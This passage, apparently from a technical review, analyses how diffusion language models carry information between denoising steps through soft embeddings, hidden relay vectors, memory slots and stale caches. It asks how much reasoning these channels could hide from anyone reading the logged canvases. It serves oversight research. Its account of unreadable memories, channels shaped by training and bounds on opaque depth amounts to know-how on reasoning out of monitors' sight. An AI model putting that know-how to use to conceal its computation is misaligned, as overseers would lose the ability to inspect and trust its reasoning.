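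1. Pass the self-conditioning matrix through a gated MLP, a small network that works on each position separately, and add the result to the embeddings of the canvas tokens.
2. Run the transformer on the sum, with attention in both directions across the canvas and access to the prompt. This gives logits $L$ for every position.
3. Divide the logits by the temperature $\tau$ and turn them into probabilities, $\hat p = \text{softmax}(L/\tau)$.
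4. Multiply the probabilities by the embedding matrix $E$ to get the next self-conditioning matrix, $S = \hat p E$.
5. Draw a candidate token at each position from $\hat p$, and use the entropies to decide which candidates to keep.
6. Put new random tokens at all the other positions.

The technical report places the MLP at the end of a step, and Engels and colleagues place it at the start of the next, but the computation is the same.

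Because the temperature is below 1, the fed-back distribution is sharper than the one the network produced. For example, two candidates with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.62 and 0.38 at the starting temperature of 0.8, and 0.73 and 0.27 at the final temperature of 0.4. The rows of $S$ therefore move closer to the embeddings of single tokens late in a run.

The rule in step 5 is called entropy-bounded sampling. The entropy of a distribution measures how uncertain it is, and is zero when one token has all the probability. The sampler sorts the positions from the lowest entropy to the highest and accepts as many as it can while

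$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} H_j - \max_{j \le k} H_j \le 0.1$$

With entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.4 and 1.2, the sampler accepts the first four positions, because their entropies without the largest sum to 0.09. Adding the fifth would raise this sum to 0.49, which exceeds the bound. The position with the lowest entropy always passes. The bound exists because the sampler draws each token independently, and this sum is an upper limit on how strongly the accepted tokens could depend on one another.

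A two-word canvas shows how the rule and the feedback work together. Suppose the network assigns equal probability to "Good morning" and "Dear all" as openings. Each position then has an entropy of about 0.69, so the rule accepts only one word, say "Good", and puts a random token in the other position. A token-only model would have to predict the second word from "Good" and that random token. DiffusionGemma also receives a soft embedding halfway between "morning" and "all", which narrows the choice to those two words.

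At every rejected position, the new token is independent of the prediction, so only $S$ carries information from the network's prediction there to the next step. DiffusionGemma starts with most positions rejected, so $S$ is the main connection between steps for much of the early run. Engels and colleagues examine $S$ closely for that reason, and they found that the model performs about as well when the feedback keeps only the few most probable tokens at each position.

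The chain ends with each canvas, because only the finished tokens go into the context for the next one and the self-conditioning matrix starts again from zeros. A canvas takes at most 48 steps. Early stopping, which counts the predictions as confident once their mean entropy is at most 0.005, lowers the average to about 12. Reinforcement learning contributed to this low average by raising the output from 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20, which cuts a canvas of 256 tokens from 51 passes to roughly 13. Fewer passes shorten the hidden chain and also leave fewer intermediate canvases to read.

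The number of steps is a poor guide to how much serial reasoning the model did. In an example from the technical report, the model needed 7 steps to generate 20 binary digits that each depended on the two before it, compared with 4 for a version in which each digit depended only on the input. But the first sequence is 0 1 1 repeated, so after a few digits the model could have continued the pattern without following the rule. A run can also be long because the model remained uncertain. On Sudoku, the released model used about 41 steps per puzzle and solved none, while a fine-tuned version used about 11 and solved 84%.

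### What a soft embedding leaves out

Multiplying probabilities by an embedding matrix loses information, because there are far more tokens than dimensions. Take a vocabulary of four tokens with embeddings in two dimensions:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (0, 1)
- C = (1, 1)
- D = (0, 0)

If the network gives A and B half of the probability each, the soft embedding is

$$\tfrac12(1,0) + \tfrac12(0,1) = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$$

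If it gives C and D half each, the result is

$$\tfrac12(1,1) + \tfrac12(0,0) = (\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$$

An even split over all four tokens also gives the same vector, as does any distribution that puts probability $q$ on each of C and D and $\tfrac12 - q$ on each of A and B, with $q$ anywhere from 0 to $\tfrac12$. Someone who saved only the vector could not tell whether the model was choosing between A and B, choosing between C and D, or had no preference among the four.

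Saved logits determine the distribution exactly once the temperature is known. One step of DiffusionGemma produces about 67 million logits, which take up 134 megabytes at two bytes each, so an average canvas of 12 steps would need about 1.6 gigabytes. An operator could save only the few most probable tokens at each position, but might miss something in the rest. The operator could also save the canvases and rerun the steps in order, starting from a matrix of zeros. This reproduces the logits apart from rounding differences, but takes as many passes as the original run.

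The logits can also be more specific than the soft embedding that the network passes on. In the example, the next pass gets the same vector in all three cases. If the canvas is the same too, the next pass will do the same thing, even though the logged prediction is "A or B" in one case and "C or D" in another.

This collision occurs because A + B = C + D, a coincidence that is less common with realistic embeddings and becomes rare as the number of dimensions grows. If the embeddings are in general position, meaning that they satisfy no special equations of this kind, two different mixtures of $k$ tokens cannot give the same vector in $d$ dimensions as long as $2k \le d+1$. This covers mixtures of up to eight tokens in RePlaid, which uses 16 dimensions, and of more than a thousand tokens with the thousands of dimensions typical of large language models. So when the probability is concentrated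 on a few tokens, the vector in principle determines those tokens and their probabilities, though they can still be hard to recover if several tokens have very similar embeddings. When the probability is spread over much of the vocabulary, as it often is early in a run, this guarantee doesn't apply and only the logits identify the distribution.

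## Hidden vectors trained to carry information between steps

Logit feedback passes a network's token predictions to the next step. Other designs pass on vectors from inside the network or keep a separate memory. These vectors and memories can hold information that the token predictions don't contain.

### What sampling discards

The designers all object that a token-only model has to work out the undecided positions afresh at every step. Rozonover, Minniti and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models*, call this a hard reset. They point out that a masked model already makes many passes, which could form one long computation if the vectors were carried from each step to the next.

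*Loopholing Discrete Diffusion* (Jo, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) adds that information is lost even when a token stays in the sequence, because the next step receives the token without its probability, so a near tie looks the same as a clear preference.

In *MetaState*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much information is lost between steps, using GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. On a subset of the problems, LLaDA's final answer was right 63% of the time, but for 79% of them the network's full prediction was right at some step of the run. They conclude that the model often finds the answer and then loses it. Some gap would appear anyway, because the higher figure counts a problem if any of up to 256 predictions was right. They also found that the hidden vectors of consecutive steps had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 in Dream and 0.98 in LLaDA,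 where 1 means the same direction. This fits repeated work better than lost work, but it is also weak evidence, since hidden vectors in Transformers often point in similar directions for other reasons.

The mask symbol is the same at every undecided position. *Continuously Augmented Discrete Diffusion model for Categorical Generative Modeling* (Zheng, Gong and colleagues, 2025) introduces CADD, a method that gives each masked position its own vector.

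| Design | Carried vector | Where it leaves the network | Where it re-enters | Tie to the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loopholing (Jo and colleagues) | One per position | After the last layer | Added to the token embeddings | The output layer computes the token scores from it |
| Relay (Rozonover and colleagues) | One per position | After the last layer | Added to the token embeddings | The output layer computes the token scores from it |
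| MetaState (Xia and colleagues) | 64 for the whole canvas | An attention module reads the last layer | Another attention module adds to the token embeddings | None |
| CADD (Zheng and colleagues) | One per position | After the prediction, as a token embedding mixed with noise | Added to the token embeddings | Built from token embeddings |

### Loopholing

Loopholing sends the last hidden vector at each position straight to the next step, beside the sampled tokens. Write $c_k$ for the canvas after step $k$, as before, and $h_k$ for the vectors that step $k$ passes on. Leaving out the noise level, which the network also receives, a step is

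$$h_k = f_\theta\big(E(c_{k-1}) + \text{LN}(h_{k-1})\big), \qquad \hat p_k = \text{softmax}(g(h_k)), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

Here $E$ looks up the token embeddings, LN (layer normalization) rescales a vector to a standard size, and $g$ is the output layer. The path from $h_{k-1}$ to $h_k$ is deterministic because it involves no sampling. Jo and colleagues considered feeding back the predicted distribution but chose the hidden vector instead because it is much smaller.

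The output layer computes the prediction from $h_k$, so the vector has to encode that prediction. But it is less constrained than a soft embedding because it doesn't have to be an average of token embeddings. Any change to $h_k$ that barely affects the scores of the likely tokens could carry other information.

Training follows the same two-pass recipe as ordinary self-conditioning, including the stop-gradient, except that the first pass supplies a hidden vector. Applying this recipe to 50% to 90% of the examples generally worked best. Training takes about 30% longer, and generation takes almost no extra time.

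| Test | Without Loopholing | With Loopholing |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on OpenWebText, masked model | 23.05 | 21.90 |
| Generative perplexity, masked model, 1,024 steps | 108.94 | 49.13 |
| Generative perplexity, random-token model, 1,024 steps | 73.95 | 28.76 |
| Countdown with four numbers, 85 million parameters | 86.5% | 94.4% |
| Countdown with five numbers, 85 million parameters | 35.7% | 41.3% |
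| Game of 24, 85 million parameters | 47% | 63% |

The perplexity rows measure fluency. As with logit feedback, the gain is small on real text and large on generated text. GPT-4.1 also rated the generated samples as more consistent and more natural. The arithmetic rows test reasoning. Game of 24 is a puzzle like Countdown, and the baseline is MGDM, a masked model designed for reasoning tasks. Jo and colleagues attribute the gains to keeping several possible solutions open for longer. The models still write out their expressions on the canvas, so these tests don't require hidden intermediate results.

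In runs of 1,024 steps, Jo and colleagues replaced the carried vector every $k$ steps with a fresh one computed from the current canvas. Generative perplexity improved as $k$ grew, so carrying information over many steps helps the model, at least in writing fluent text.

### Relay and backpropagation through time

Relay carries the same vector along the same route as Loopholing, but trains the network to make that vector useful to later steps. It trains with backpropagation through time, a method long used for recurrent networks, which runs several steps and then passes the gradient of the later losses back through the carried vector into the earlier steps. Rozonover and colleagues run this over windows of two passes.

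1. Start from a fully masked canvas, with zeros for the carried vector.
2. Run the network and compute the loss at the masked positions.
3. Use the network's confidence to choose which positions to open, and fill them with the correct tokens.
4. Run the network on the new canvas with the carried vector, and compute the loss again.
5. Update the weights using both losses, then continue from the resulting canvas and vector until no masks remain.

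If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the two losses and $h_1$ is the vector that passes between the passes, then the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta(L_1 + L_2) = G_1 + G_2 + \left(\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial h_1}$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the effects of the weights within each pass on that pass's own loss. The last term, which rewards the first pass for writing a useful message, is the one that a stop-gradient removes.

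Rozonover and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard puzzles with 17 clues each, using a four-layer network. "Rollouts" in the table means following steps 1 to 5 instead of masking each example at random. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Training | Puzzles solved | Passes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Random masks, no carried vector | 20.3% | 13.8 |
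| Rollouts, no carried vector | 38.7% | 12.5 |
| Rollouts, carried vector with stop-gradient | 58.4% | 7.6 |
| Rollouts, carried vector with backpropagation through time | 62.7% | 7.4 |

These are gains in reasoning as well as speed, and extra parameters can't explain them, because the channel adds only 768 parameters to a network of about 7.1 million. Most of the benefit remains with a stop-gradient. Backpropagation through time adds 4.3 percentage points in this setting and 2.6 when the input and output embeddings have separate weights. Those differences are modest compared with the variation between training runs, which had standard deviations of up to about 3 points. On puzzles that need no guessing, the increases were 5.7 and 2.5 points, respectively.

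The Sudoku network also shows how little a prediction can constrain the hidden vector behind it. The network's vocabulary has 17 symbols, and its hidden vectors have 384 dimensions. Seventeen scores can constrain at most 17 dimensions, so the vector at each cell can vary in at least 367 others without changing the prediction. A large language model has many more tokens than dimensions, so its hidden vectors can vary far less without affecting the prediction, though changes that affect only very unlikely tokens would still be hard to notice.

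Longer windows didn't help. Models solved 64.8% of puzzles in a larger validation set with two passes, 64.4% with three and 63.6% with four, and one of the six four-pass runs diverged. Either messages that help only after several steps add little in Sudoku, or training was too unstable for the models to learn them.

For a larger test, Rozonover and colleagues fine-tuned Fast-dLLM v2, a diffusion model with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured it on two sets of short programming problems:

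| Training | HumanEval solved | HumanEval passes | MBPP solved | MBPP passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.4% | 130.7 | 43.9% | 84.8 |
| Rollouts, no carried vector | 42.7% | 118.4 | 46.6% | 76.6 |
| Carried vector with stop-gradient | 38.4% | 104.4 | 43.1% | 80.1 |
| Carried vector with backpropagation through time | 42.1% | 88.3 | 46.6% | 78.8 |

The right baseline for the channel is the model with rollouts and no carried vector. Against that model, Relay solved one fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems and needed 25% fewer passes. On MBPP it solved the same share with slightly more passes. So at this scale the channel mainly saved time, and only on HumanEval. Rozonover and colleagues report a latency reduction of up to 32%, but that figure compares Relay with ordinary fine-tuning. It also counts passes, so it leaves out the small amount of time spent handling the vector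 in each pass.

### MetaState

MetaState attaches a memory to a finished model without changing the model's weights. The memory consists of 64 slots of 1,024 numbers each, and its size doesn't depend on the length of the canvas. Xia and colleagues added it to LLaDA and Dream. Each step works as follows:

1. A module called the Injector reads the slots and adds a correction to each token embedding.
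2. The frozen model runs on the corrected embeddings and makes its prediction.
3. The Mixer reads the model's last layer into the slots, using attention to pick out what each slot needs.
4. The Updater combines the old contents $s$ with new candidate contents $\tilde s$.

The update rule comes from the gated recurrent unit, a standard component of recurrent networks:

$$s_{\text{new}} = (1-z)\odot s + z \odot \tilde s$$

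The gate $z$ takes a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the memory, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With a gate of 0.1 at every step, about 35% of the original value remains after ten steps. With a gate near 0, a value can last for the whole run. This makes it easy for the network to store a hidden digit, whereas with logit feedback the digit lasts only if the network happens to preserve it from step to step.

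Nothing ties the slots to the vocabulary, since they don't belong to positions and no output layer turns them into tokens. Apart from a penalty on large values, training shapes their contents only through the predictions of later steps. After a warm-up pass, training runs four steps, filling a random set of positions with the correct tokens each time, and uses backpropagation through time across the four steps. The new modules are about 0.6% of the model's size, and training them on 50,000 example conversations took less than three hours on two GPUs for the instruction-tuned models. Someone with modest resources could therefore add a memory that people can't read to an open model.

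| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream Instruct | 74.8 | 45.0 | 56.1 | 51.0 |
| with MetaState | 78.1 | 46.6 | 59.8 | 55.0 |
| LLaDA Instruct | 78.5 | 36.8 | 37.2 | 26.0 |
| with MetaState | 79.5 | 37.8 | 39.6 | 32.2 |

The gains average 2.9 percentage points, and they concern reasoning more than fluency because all of these benchmarks test mathematics or programming. Some are too small to separate from chance. For example, LLaDA Instruct gained 0.76 points on GSM8K over several random seeds, less than one standard deviation. Each pass also became slower, and generating a sample took about 14% to 15% longer. Both the original and the modified models reused cached activations during these tests, so the baseline wasn't a token-only model.

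The Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, gained an average of 6.2 points, but their gains are harder to interpret. The 50,000 examples come from an instruction-tuning dataset, so the new modules may have taught the Base models to behave more like their tuned versions. LLaDA Base rose from 67.4% to 77.9% on GSM8K, close to LLaDA Instruct's 78.5%. In a related test, its number of passes per problem fell from about 154 to 100, almost exactly what LLaDA Instruct needed. Xia and colleagues checked this explanation for the Instruct models by fine-tuning them on the same examples with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights. Over four comparisons, LoRA raised the average by 0.8 points and MetaState raised it by 2.6. The researchers report no such check for the Base models.

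When Xia and colleagues reset the memory's previous state to zero at every step, Dream Instruct kept about four fifths of its average gain, so most of its improvement doesn't depend on accumulated memory. LLaDA Instruct, however, fell to 62.6% on GSM8K, which shows that the modified model depends on the memory. That drop overstates the memory's benefit, because the original model scores 78.5% without MetaState.

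### CADD

CADD runs a continuous diffusion process alongside the masking process. When the training procedure masks a token, it keeps the token's embedding and adds random noise to it, with more noise at higher noise levels. At each masked position, the network receives the sum of the mask symbol's embedding and this noisy vector $z$.

During generation there is no true token to start from, so the sampler uses the network's guess. If a position stays masked, its next vector is

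$$z_{\text{new}} = a\,\hat z_0 + b\,z + \text{noise}$$

where $\hat z_0$ is either the embedding of the most probable token (the hard option) or the soft embedding. The noise schedule fixes $a$, $b$ and the amount of noise. For example, if the share of the signal that remains goes from a quarter to a half in one step, $a$ and $b$ are both about 0.47 and the noise has a variance of one third. The old vector and the new guess then count equally.

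Of the four designs, this one has the strongest tie to the vocabulary. With the hard option, which Zheng and colleagues use in their main experiments, $z$ is a weighted sum of the embeddings of earlier guesses, plus noise. Anyone who logged the guessed tokens and the noise could rebuild $z$ exactly.

Training needs only one pass per example and the ordinary loss on masked tokens. The training procedure builds $z$ from the correct answer and adds noise, so the network never produces $z$ itself. During generation, $z$ may instead carry noisy information about a wrong guess. The network cannot distinguish these cases, so an early mistake could reinforce itself, although the added noise gives later steps some chance to move away from it.

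CADD has the same number of parameters as a masked model and took the same time to generate 5,000 text samples. On OpenWebText, its samples scored better than those of MDLM, the masked baseline, at every number of steps tested. Its generative perplexity (lower is better) fell from 44.6 at 1,024 steps to 35.3 at 4,096, while MDLM's got slightly worse. Zheng and colleagues also trained a model in the same way as DiffuCoder, a masked diffusion model for programming, but with CADD's loss instead of the masked loss. It solved 72.0% of HumanEval, compared with DiffuCoder's 67.1%, and 17.6% of the harder BigCodeBench-Hard, compared with 12.8%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the error score fell from 4.66 to 2.88. The similar gain on images suggests that much of the benefit comes from more gradual guessing, which has little to do with reasoning.

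### What each training signal teaches a model to write

Rozonover and colleagues distinguish between learning to use a hidden state and learning to generate one. As in ordinary self-conditioning, a stop-gradient allows only the first, so the model gets no direct training signal for what to store in the hidden state.

In an extreme case, Xia and colleagues trained a version of MetaState that kept its memory but blocked gradients between steps. Each step makes its prediction before it updates the memory, so the loss on the text can't reach the modules that write the memory, and only the Injector learns from the text. This version still averaged 52.1% on the Instruct models, compared with 50.7% for the originals and 53.6% for the full method. On MATH-500, however, it did worse than the original models, scoring 43.4% against 45.0% for Dream and 34.4% against 36.8% for LLaDA. So a model can benefit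 from a memory it wasn't trained to write, but on the hardest mathematics it needed training in what to store.

Backpropagation through time trains the network to write messages that improve later predictions, whether or not those messages resemble text. It only credits improvements within its window of steps. Relay's window is two passes, so training gives no direct credit for storing a digit that becomes useful three steps later. But the same weights produce the message at every step, so a network that learns to copy useful information to the next step may keep copying it over a whole run.

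Outcome-based reinforcement learning works on complete runs and rewards only the final result $R$. The basic form of the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_{k}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c_k \mid c_{k-1}, h_{k-1})\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of the sampled canvas. If training follows the dependence of $h_{k-1}$ on the weights, this becomes backpropagation through time with a reward in place of the text loss. If it treats $h_{k-1}$ as a fixed input, the credit goes only to the choice of tokens. Those tokens still affect what the network writes into the channel at the next step. Suppose that filling the early canvas with dots happens to leave the channel in a state that leads to more correct answers. The reward then reinforces the dots, with no gradient passing through the channel. Nothing in the reward itself favours a canvas that explains the answer.

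Reinforcement learning could shape the carried vector more directly in CADD. CADD samples this vector from a known distribution, so training could treat it as an action, like a token, and make vectors that preceded good answers more likely.

The experiments support the claims about stop-gradients and backpropagation through time, though the differences are modest. The claim about reinforcement learning is based on how the method works, because no experiment on these four designs used it to train a channel. Xia and colleagues attached MetaState to LLaDA 1.5, a version of LLaDA trained with reinforcement learning, and its GSM8K score rose from 80.7% to 82.6%. But the reinforcement learning took place before the memory was added, and the model's weights stayed frozen afterwards, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn to store if it were trained on rewards.

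### The comparison with recurrent networks

Jo and colleagues compare Loopholing to a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence by updating a hidden state at each step. In their comparison, the carried vector is the hidden state, and the sampled tokens are the outputs, which return as inputs at the next step. The main difference they see is that a recurrent network usually has to run through its steps during training, while Loopholing trains on single noise levels drawn at random.

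By that standard, Relay and MetaState are closer to recurrent networks than Loopholing is, because both train on sequences of steps and pass gradients back through the state. The comparison matters for hidden reasoning because a recurrent network's state can carry a computation forward even if little of it appears in the outputs. Each update here is a pass through a whole Transformer, which can do much more than the small update of a classic recurrent network.

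*Why Do Few-Step Text Latents Fail When Image Latents Work?* (Wang, 2026) gives a reason to think that tokens are still essential. Wang argues that a smooth, deterministic process has trouble choosing between words in a few steps, because a tiny error near the boundary between two words changes the output. Language models avoid this through categorical commitment, which means that they select a definite token and later computation depends on it. Wang includes Loopholing among these models because its hidden path complements the sampled tokens rather than replacing them.

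An experiment on Dream supports the general point. Wang kept the sampling distribution the same but stopped the model from committing to tokens during the run. Perplexity rose from 7.3 to 38.6, and the effective length of the text fell from 99 to 22. Some of the damage may come from unfamiliar inputs, since Dream had learned to work with committed tokens. The test also didn't include a model with a trained hidden channel.

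Wang mentions Loopholing only in passing and doesn't discuss the comparison with recurrent networks, but the two positions are compatible. A recurrent language model also samples a definite token at each step, and its hidden state still carries information that the tokens don't show. Because the model commits to its output through tokens, the channel is unlikely to be able to produce fluent text alone, but this doesn't limit how much of the reasoning behind a token happened in the channel.

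### Why a higher score doesn't establish hidden reasoning

If a model does better with a channel than without it in a fair comparison, the channel is useful, but it may not support a chain of hidden steps. It could instead save the network from repeating work, help make positions consistent with one another before any of them is final, or store an intermediate result computed in a single pass. In the last case, the network retains more information without reasoning for longer.

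The Sudoku results show how hard these are to tell apart. With backpropagation through time, Relay used 7.4 passes of four layers per puzzle, or about 30 layers in sequence, while the version without a carried vector used about 50 and solved far fewer puzzles. Relay's advantage therefore can't come from doing more serial computation in total. It may come from keeping a list of the digits still possible in each cell, which the other version has to work out again after every step. Relay may also have made deductions in one pass that depended on hidden deductions from an earlier one. Either would raise the score, and Rozonover and colleagues leave open what the carried vector encodes.

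Xia and colleagues come closer to showing what a channel contains. They trained a linear scorer to rank candidate numbers using only MetaState's memory, and checked how highly it ranked the correct intermediate values of GSM8K problems. The score is the average of one divided by the correct value's rank, so a perfect score is 1. For values not yet visible in the response, the scorer reached 0.59 with LLaDA and 0.55 with Dream. The best of the controls, which included favoring numbers already in the question, reached 0.36 and 0.35.

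The memory therefore holds numerical information that the visible text doesn't yet contain. But the frozen model could have computed each number in a single pass, and the memory could have just stored it. To demonstrate a longer hidden chain, an experiment would have to show that the model used one unwritten number to compute another in a later step, and that changing the stored number changed the result.

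## Cached keys, values and features reused across steps

A model can use a cache without being trained to do so, unlike a soft embedding, a relay vector or a memory slot. To save time, the software that runs the model stores part of what the network computed at one denoising step and reuses it at later steps. If the canvas has changed in between, the later steps receive information about an earlier version of it.

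### Why caching is exact in a left-to-right model

Each attention layer turns the vector at every position into a query, a key and a value. To update position $i$, the layer compares that position's query with the keys of all the positions it can attend to, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

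Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key. The rest of the layer processes $z_i$, and the next layer computes new queries, keys and values from the result.

In an autoregressive model, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a later token can't change the keys and values of earlier tokens in any layer. Reusing cached keys and values therefore gives the same output as recomputing them, apart from rounding.

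In LLaDA and Dream, every position attends to every other. When the sampler fills in one token, the first layer's output changes at all positions, and so do the keys and values in every layer above it. Any cache from before the change is then stale, and using it gives only an approximation. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025) also point out in *dKV-Cache* that a diffusion sampler selects which positions to fill only after the pass has finished, whereas an autoregressive model always fills the next position and can compute a query for that position alone. Without a cache, generating $L$ tokens in $L$ steps takes computation proportional to $L^3$, compared with $L^2$ for an autoregressive model that has one.

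In a model like LLaDA, which has no step number or carried vector in its input, a layer-1 key depends only on the token at its own position, so a cached copy stays exact until that token changes. Errors begin at layer 2, where keys also reflect information from other positions. This fits a finding in *Attention Is All You Need For KV Cache In Diffusion Llms* that keys and values change more from step to step in deeper layers.

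Keys and values often change little between steps. Ma and colleagues found that they stayed similar across steps as LLaDA wrote 128 tokens in 128 steps. They fluctuated while a position was still masked, changed most at the step that filled it, and then settled. In *Fast-dLLM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found cosine similarities close to 1 between nearby steps and lower ones between distant steps, on a scale that goes down to 0.84. High similarity suggests that reusing cached values could save time, but a small difference between two vectors can still affect the layers that use them, so accuracy tests are better evidence that a stale cache does little damage.

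### Block-wise and delayed caching

Fast-dLLM divides the answer into blocks, usually of 32 tokens, and completes them from left to right. Its PrefixCache version stores the keys and values of the prompt and the finished blocks, and recomputes the current block and the masked positions after it at every step. DualCache also stores the keys and values of those later masked positions, so only the current block goes through the network. Both versions keep the cache fixed while the sampler works on a block, then recompute it for old and new tokens when the block is complete. The sampler can combine this refresh with an ordinary denoising pass, so it adds no computation compared with running without a cache.

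A larger block saves more time but leaves the cache stale for longer. Wu and colleagues found that small blocks gave the best accuracy and chose a block size of 32 as a compromise. But LLaDA-V, a version of LLaDA that also takes images as input, lost more than 8% of its accuracy on a visual mathematics test when the block size went from 96 to 8. For that model, they kept the full block length and refreshed the cache during the block instead.

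dKV-Cache doesn't need blocks. Its main version, dKV-Cache-Decode, stores keys and values only for positions that already hold a token, and recomputes the masked positions at every step. Every $N$ steps it discards the whole cache and computes everything again.

The "d" in dKV-Cache stands for "delayed". Suppose the sampler fills position 9 at step 20. Position 9 was still a mask when the network ran at that step, so its keys and values describe a mask, and caching them would give later steps the wrong token. dKV-Cache therefore stores the keys and values from step 21, when the new token is first part of the network's input. On GSM8K, when the sampler took a large share of its keys and values from the cache, accuracy stayed close to the original with the delay but fell to nearly zero without it.

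Two variants save more time by recomputing less. dKV-Cache-Prefill never refreshes the prompt's cached keys and values, on the grounds that prompt tokens attend mostly to one another. dKV-Cache-Greedy recomputes only the token it is filling, the one it filled just before, and optionally a small window of neighbours.

| Scheme | Model | Test | Accuracy without cache | Accuracy with cache | Speed-up |
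|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-dLLM, PrefixCache | LLaDA | GSM8K | 79.3% | 79.5% | 3.2× |
| Fast-dLLM, PrefixCache | LLaDA | IFEval | 57.1% | 53.6% | 1.3× |
| Fast-dLLM, PrefixCache | Dream | HumanEval | 49.4% | 53.7% | 1.5× |
| Fast-dLLM, PrefixCache | Dream | MBPP | 56.6% | 53.2% | 3.1× |
| dKV-Cache-Decode | LLaDA | GSM8K | 77.6% | 78.9% | 1.9× |
| dKV-Cache-Decode | LLaDA | HumanEval | 39.6% | 46.3% | 1.9× |
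| dKV-Cache-Decode | LLaDA | GPQA | 30.8% | 28.1% | 2.4× |
| dKV-Cache-Prefill | Dream | GSM8K | 76.9% | 75.7% | 3.5× |
| dKV-Cache-Prefill | Dream | GPQA | 36.8% | 35.3% | 10.2× |
| dKV-Cache-Greedy | LLaDA | GSM8K | 72.3% | 67.9% | 1.7× |

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The Fast-dLLM rows cover answers of up to 256 tokens and show the effect of the cache alone. Accuracy falls by more than three points in two of these four results, although Wu and colleagues describe it as staying within one or two points of the original. Their largest reported speed-up, 27.6 times, comes mostly from filling several tokens per step, which alone made LLaDA 13.3 times faster. DualCache roughly doubled the speed again.

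The tenfold speed-up for dKV-Cache-Prefill comes from a test with a long prompt and a short answer, where not recomputing the prompt saves the most computation. The baseline for dKV-Cache-Greedy is low because it fills in tokens in random order.

Caching usually lowers accuracy less than taking fewer steps does. On GSM8K, halving the number of steps doubled Dream's speed and lowered its accuracy from 76.9% to 68.1%, whereas dKV-Cache-Decode gave a similar speed-up with 76.6% accuracy. Caching also doesn't reduce the number of canvases, which is an advantage for anyone who reads them.

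### Feature caching and adaptive refresh

A sampler can also store other intermediate results, such as the output of an attention block or a whole layer, which is called feature caching. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe in *dLLM-Cache* that the network repeats nearly the same calculations for the prompt, which never changes, and for the parts of the answer that have barely changed. Their method keeps the prompt's results for many steps and recomputes only the answer tokens whose internal signals have changed the most since the last refresh.

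Refresh rules of this kind are adaptive because they depend on what the network computes instead of a fixed schedule. *d²Cache*, by Jiang, Cai and colleagues, selects tokens in two stages at every step, updates their keys and values, and reuses the cached ones for all other tokens.

*Attention Is All You Need For KV Cache In Diffusion Llms* introduces Elastic-Cache, which refreshes only the deeper layers because the shallow ones change less. It also caches distant masked positions in blocks, because they mainly signal the length of the answer. It determines when to refresh by monitoring the token that receives the most attention. That token's keys and values drift the least, so if they have changed, the others have probably changed more.

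Checking many tokens or layers itself takes time. *EntropyCache*, by Cheong, Son and colleagues, uses a signal that is faster to check, the highest entropy among the distributions of the tokens the sampler has just filled in. They found that this entropy rises and falls with the drift in the cache, and the computation needed to check it doesn't grow with the context length or the number of layers. *Flash-dLLM* (2026), another work on faster caching, combines key-value caching with parallel decoding and is designed to use less memory.

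### Why a same-layer cache adds no opaque depth

If each layer reads only what that same layer stored, a stale cache doesn't allow the long hidden chains that self-conditioning does, even though it links denoising steps through vectors that nobody can read. This argument applies Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition of opaque serial depth to caches and doesn't come from the caching papers.

Let $x_k^\ell(i)$ be the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ at step $k$, and let $x_k^0(i)$ be the embedding of the token there. Suppose the sampler last refreshed position $j$'s key and value at layer $\ell$ during step $m_j$, which may be the current step or an earlier one. Then

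$$x_k^\ell(i) = F_\ell\Big(x_k^{\ell-1}(i),\; \big\{x_{m_j}^{\ell-1}(j)\big\}_j\Big)$$

where $F_\ell$ includes computing the keys and values. The vectors on the right come from different steps, but all of them come from layer $\ell - 1$. If $D_\ell$ is the longest opaque path to any vector after layer $\ell$, at any step, and one layer has depth $\delta$, then

$$D_0 = 0, \qquad D_\ell \le D_{\ell-1} + \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D_N \le N\delta$$

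for a network of $N$ layers. The bound is the depth of one pass, and the number of steps doesn't appear in it. A path can stay at one layer for as many steps as the cache lasts, but it can only continue upward. At the top it ends in a token, which the log records. The bound assumes that the tokens on each canvas count as readable, as in the token-only case.

Feature caching, in which the sampler reuses a whole layer's output from an earlier step, does not add computational depth, because the cached output took no more layers to compute than a fresh one would have.

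An auditor with all the saved canvases and the refresh times can use the equation to rebuild the cache, computing layer 1 for every step at once, then layer 2, and so on to the top. This takes as much computation as running the model on every canvas, but has the serial depth of a single pass. A same-layer stale cache is therefore grade 2 carryover. It gives the model access to canvases that the sampler has overwritten, but does not allow a longer chain of reasoning.

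Unlike caching, self-conditioning returns information from the last layer to the first, so every step can add a full pass to the path. In the toy sampler, where one doubling takes a whole pass, a stale cache could store a half-finished doubling for a later step to complete. That step couldn't then start another doubling, because the completed digit appears only at the top of the network. Self-conditioning could pass the digit back to the bottom without writing it on the canvas.

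Autoregressive models rely on the same property. A cache links thousands of their passes, yet their opaque depth is that of one pass. Sheffield and colleagues discuss an alternative definition that would limit how many bits a model can output at a time. They say it would be unreasonable to treat a model as deep only because it uses caching, but they warn that one pass could store thousands of bits for later passes to use, which would defeat the limit. A stale cache raises the same concern, since it can hold a lot of information without adding depth.

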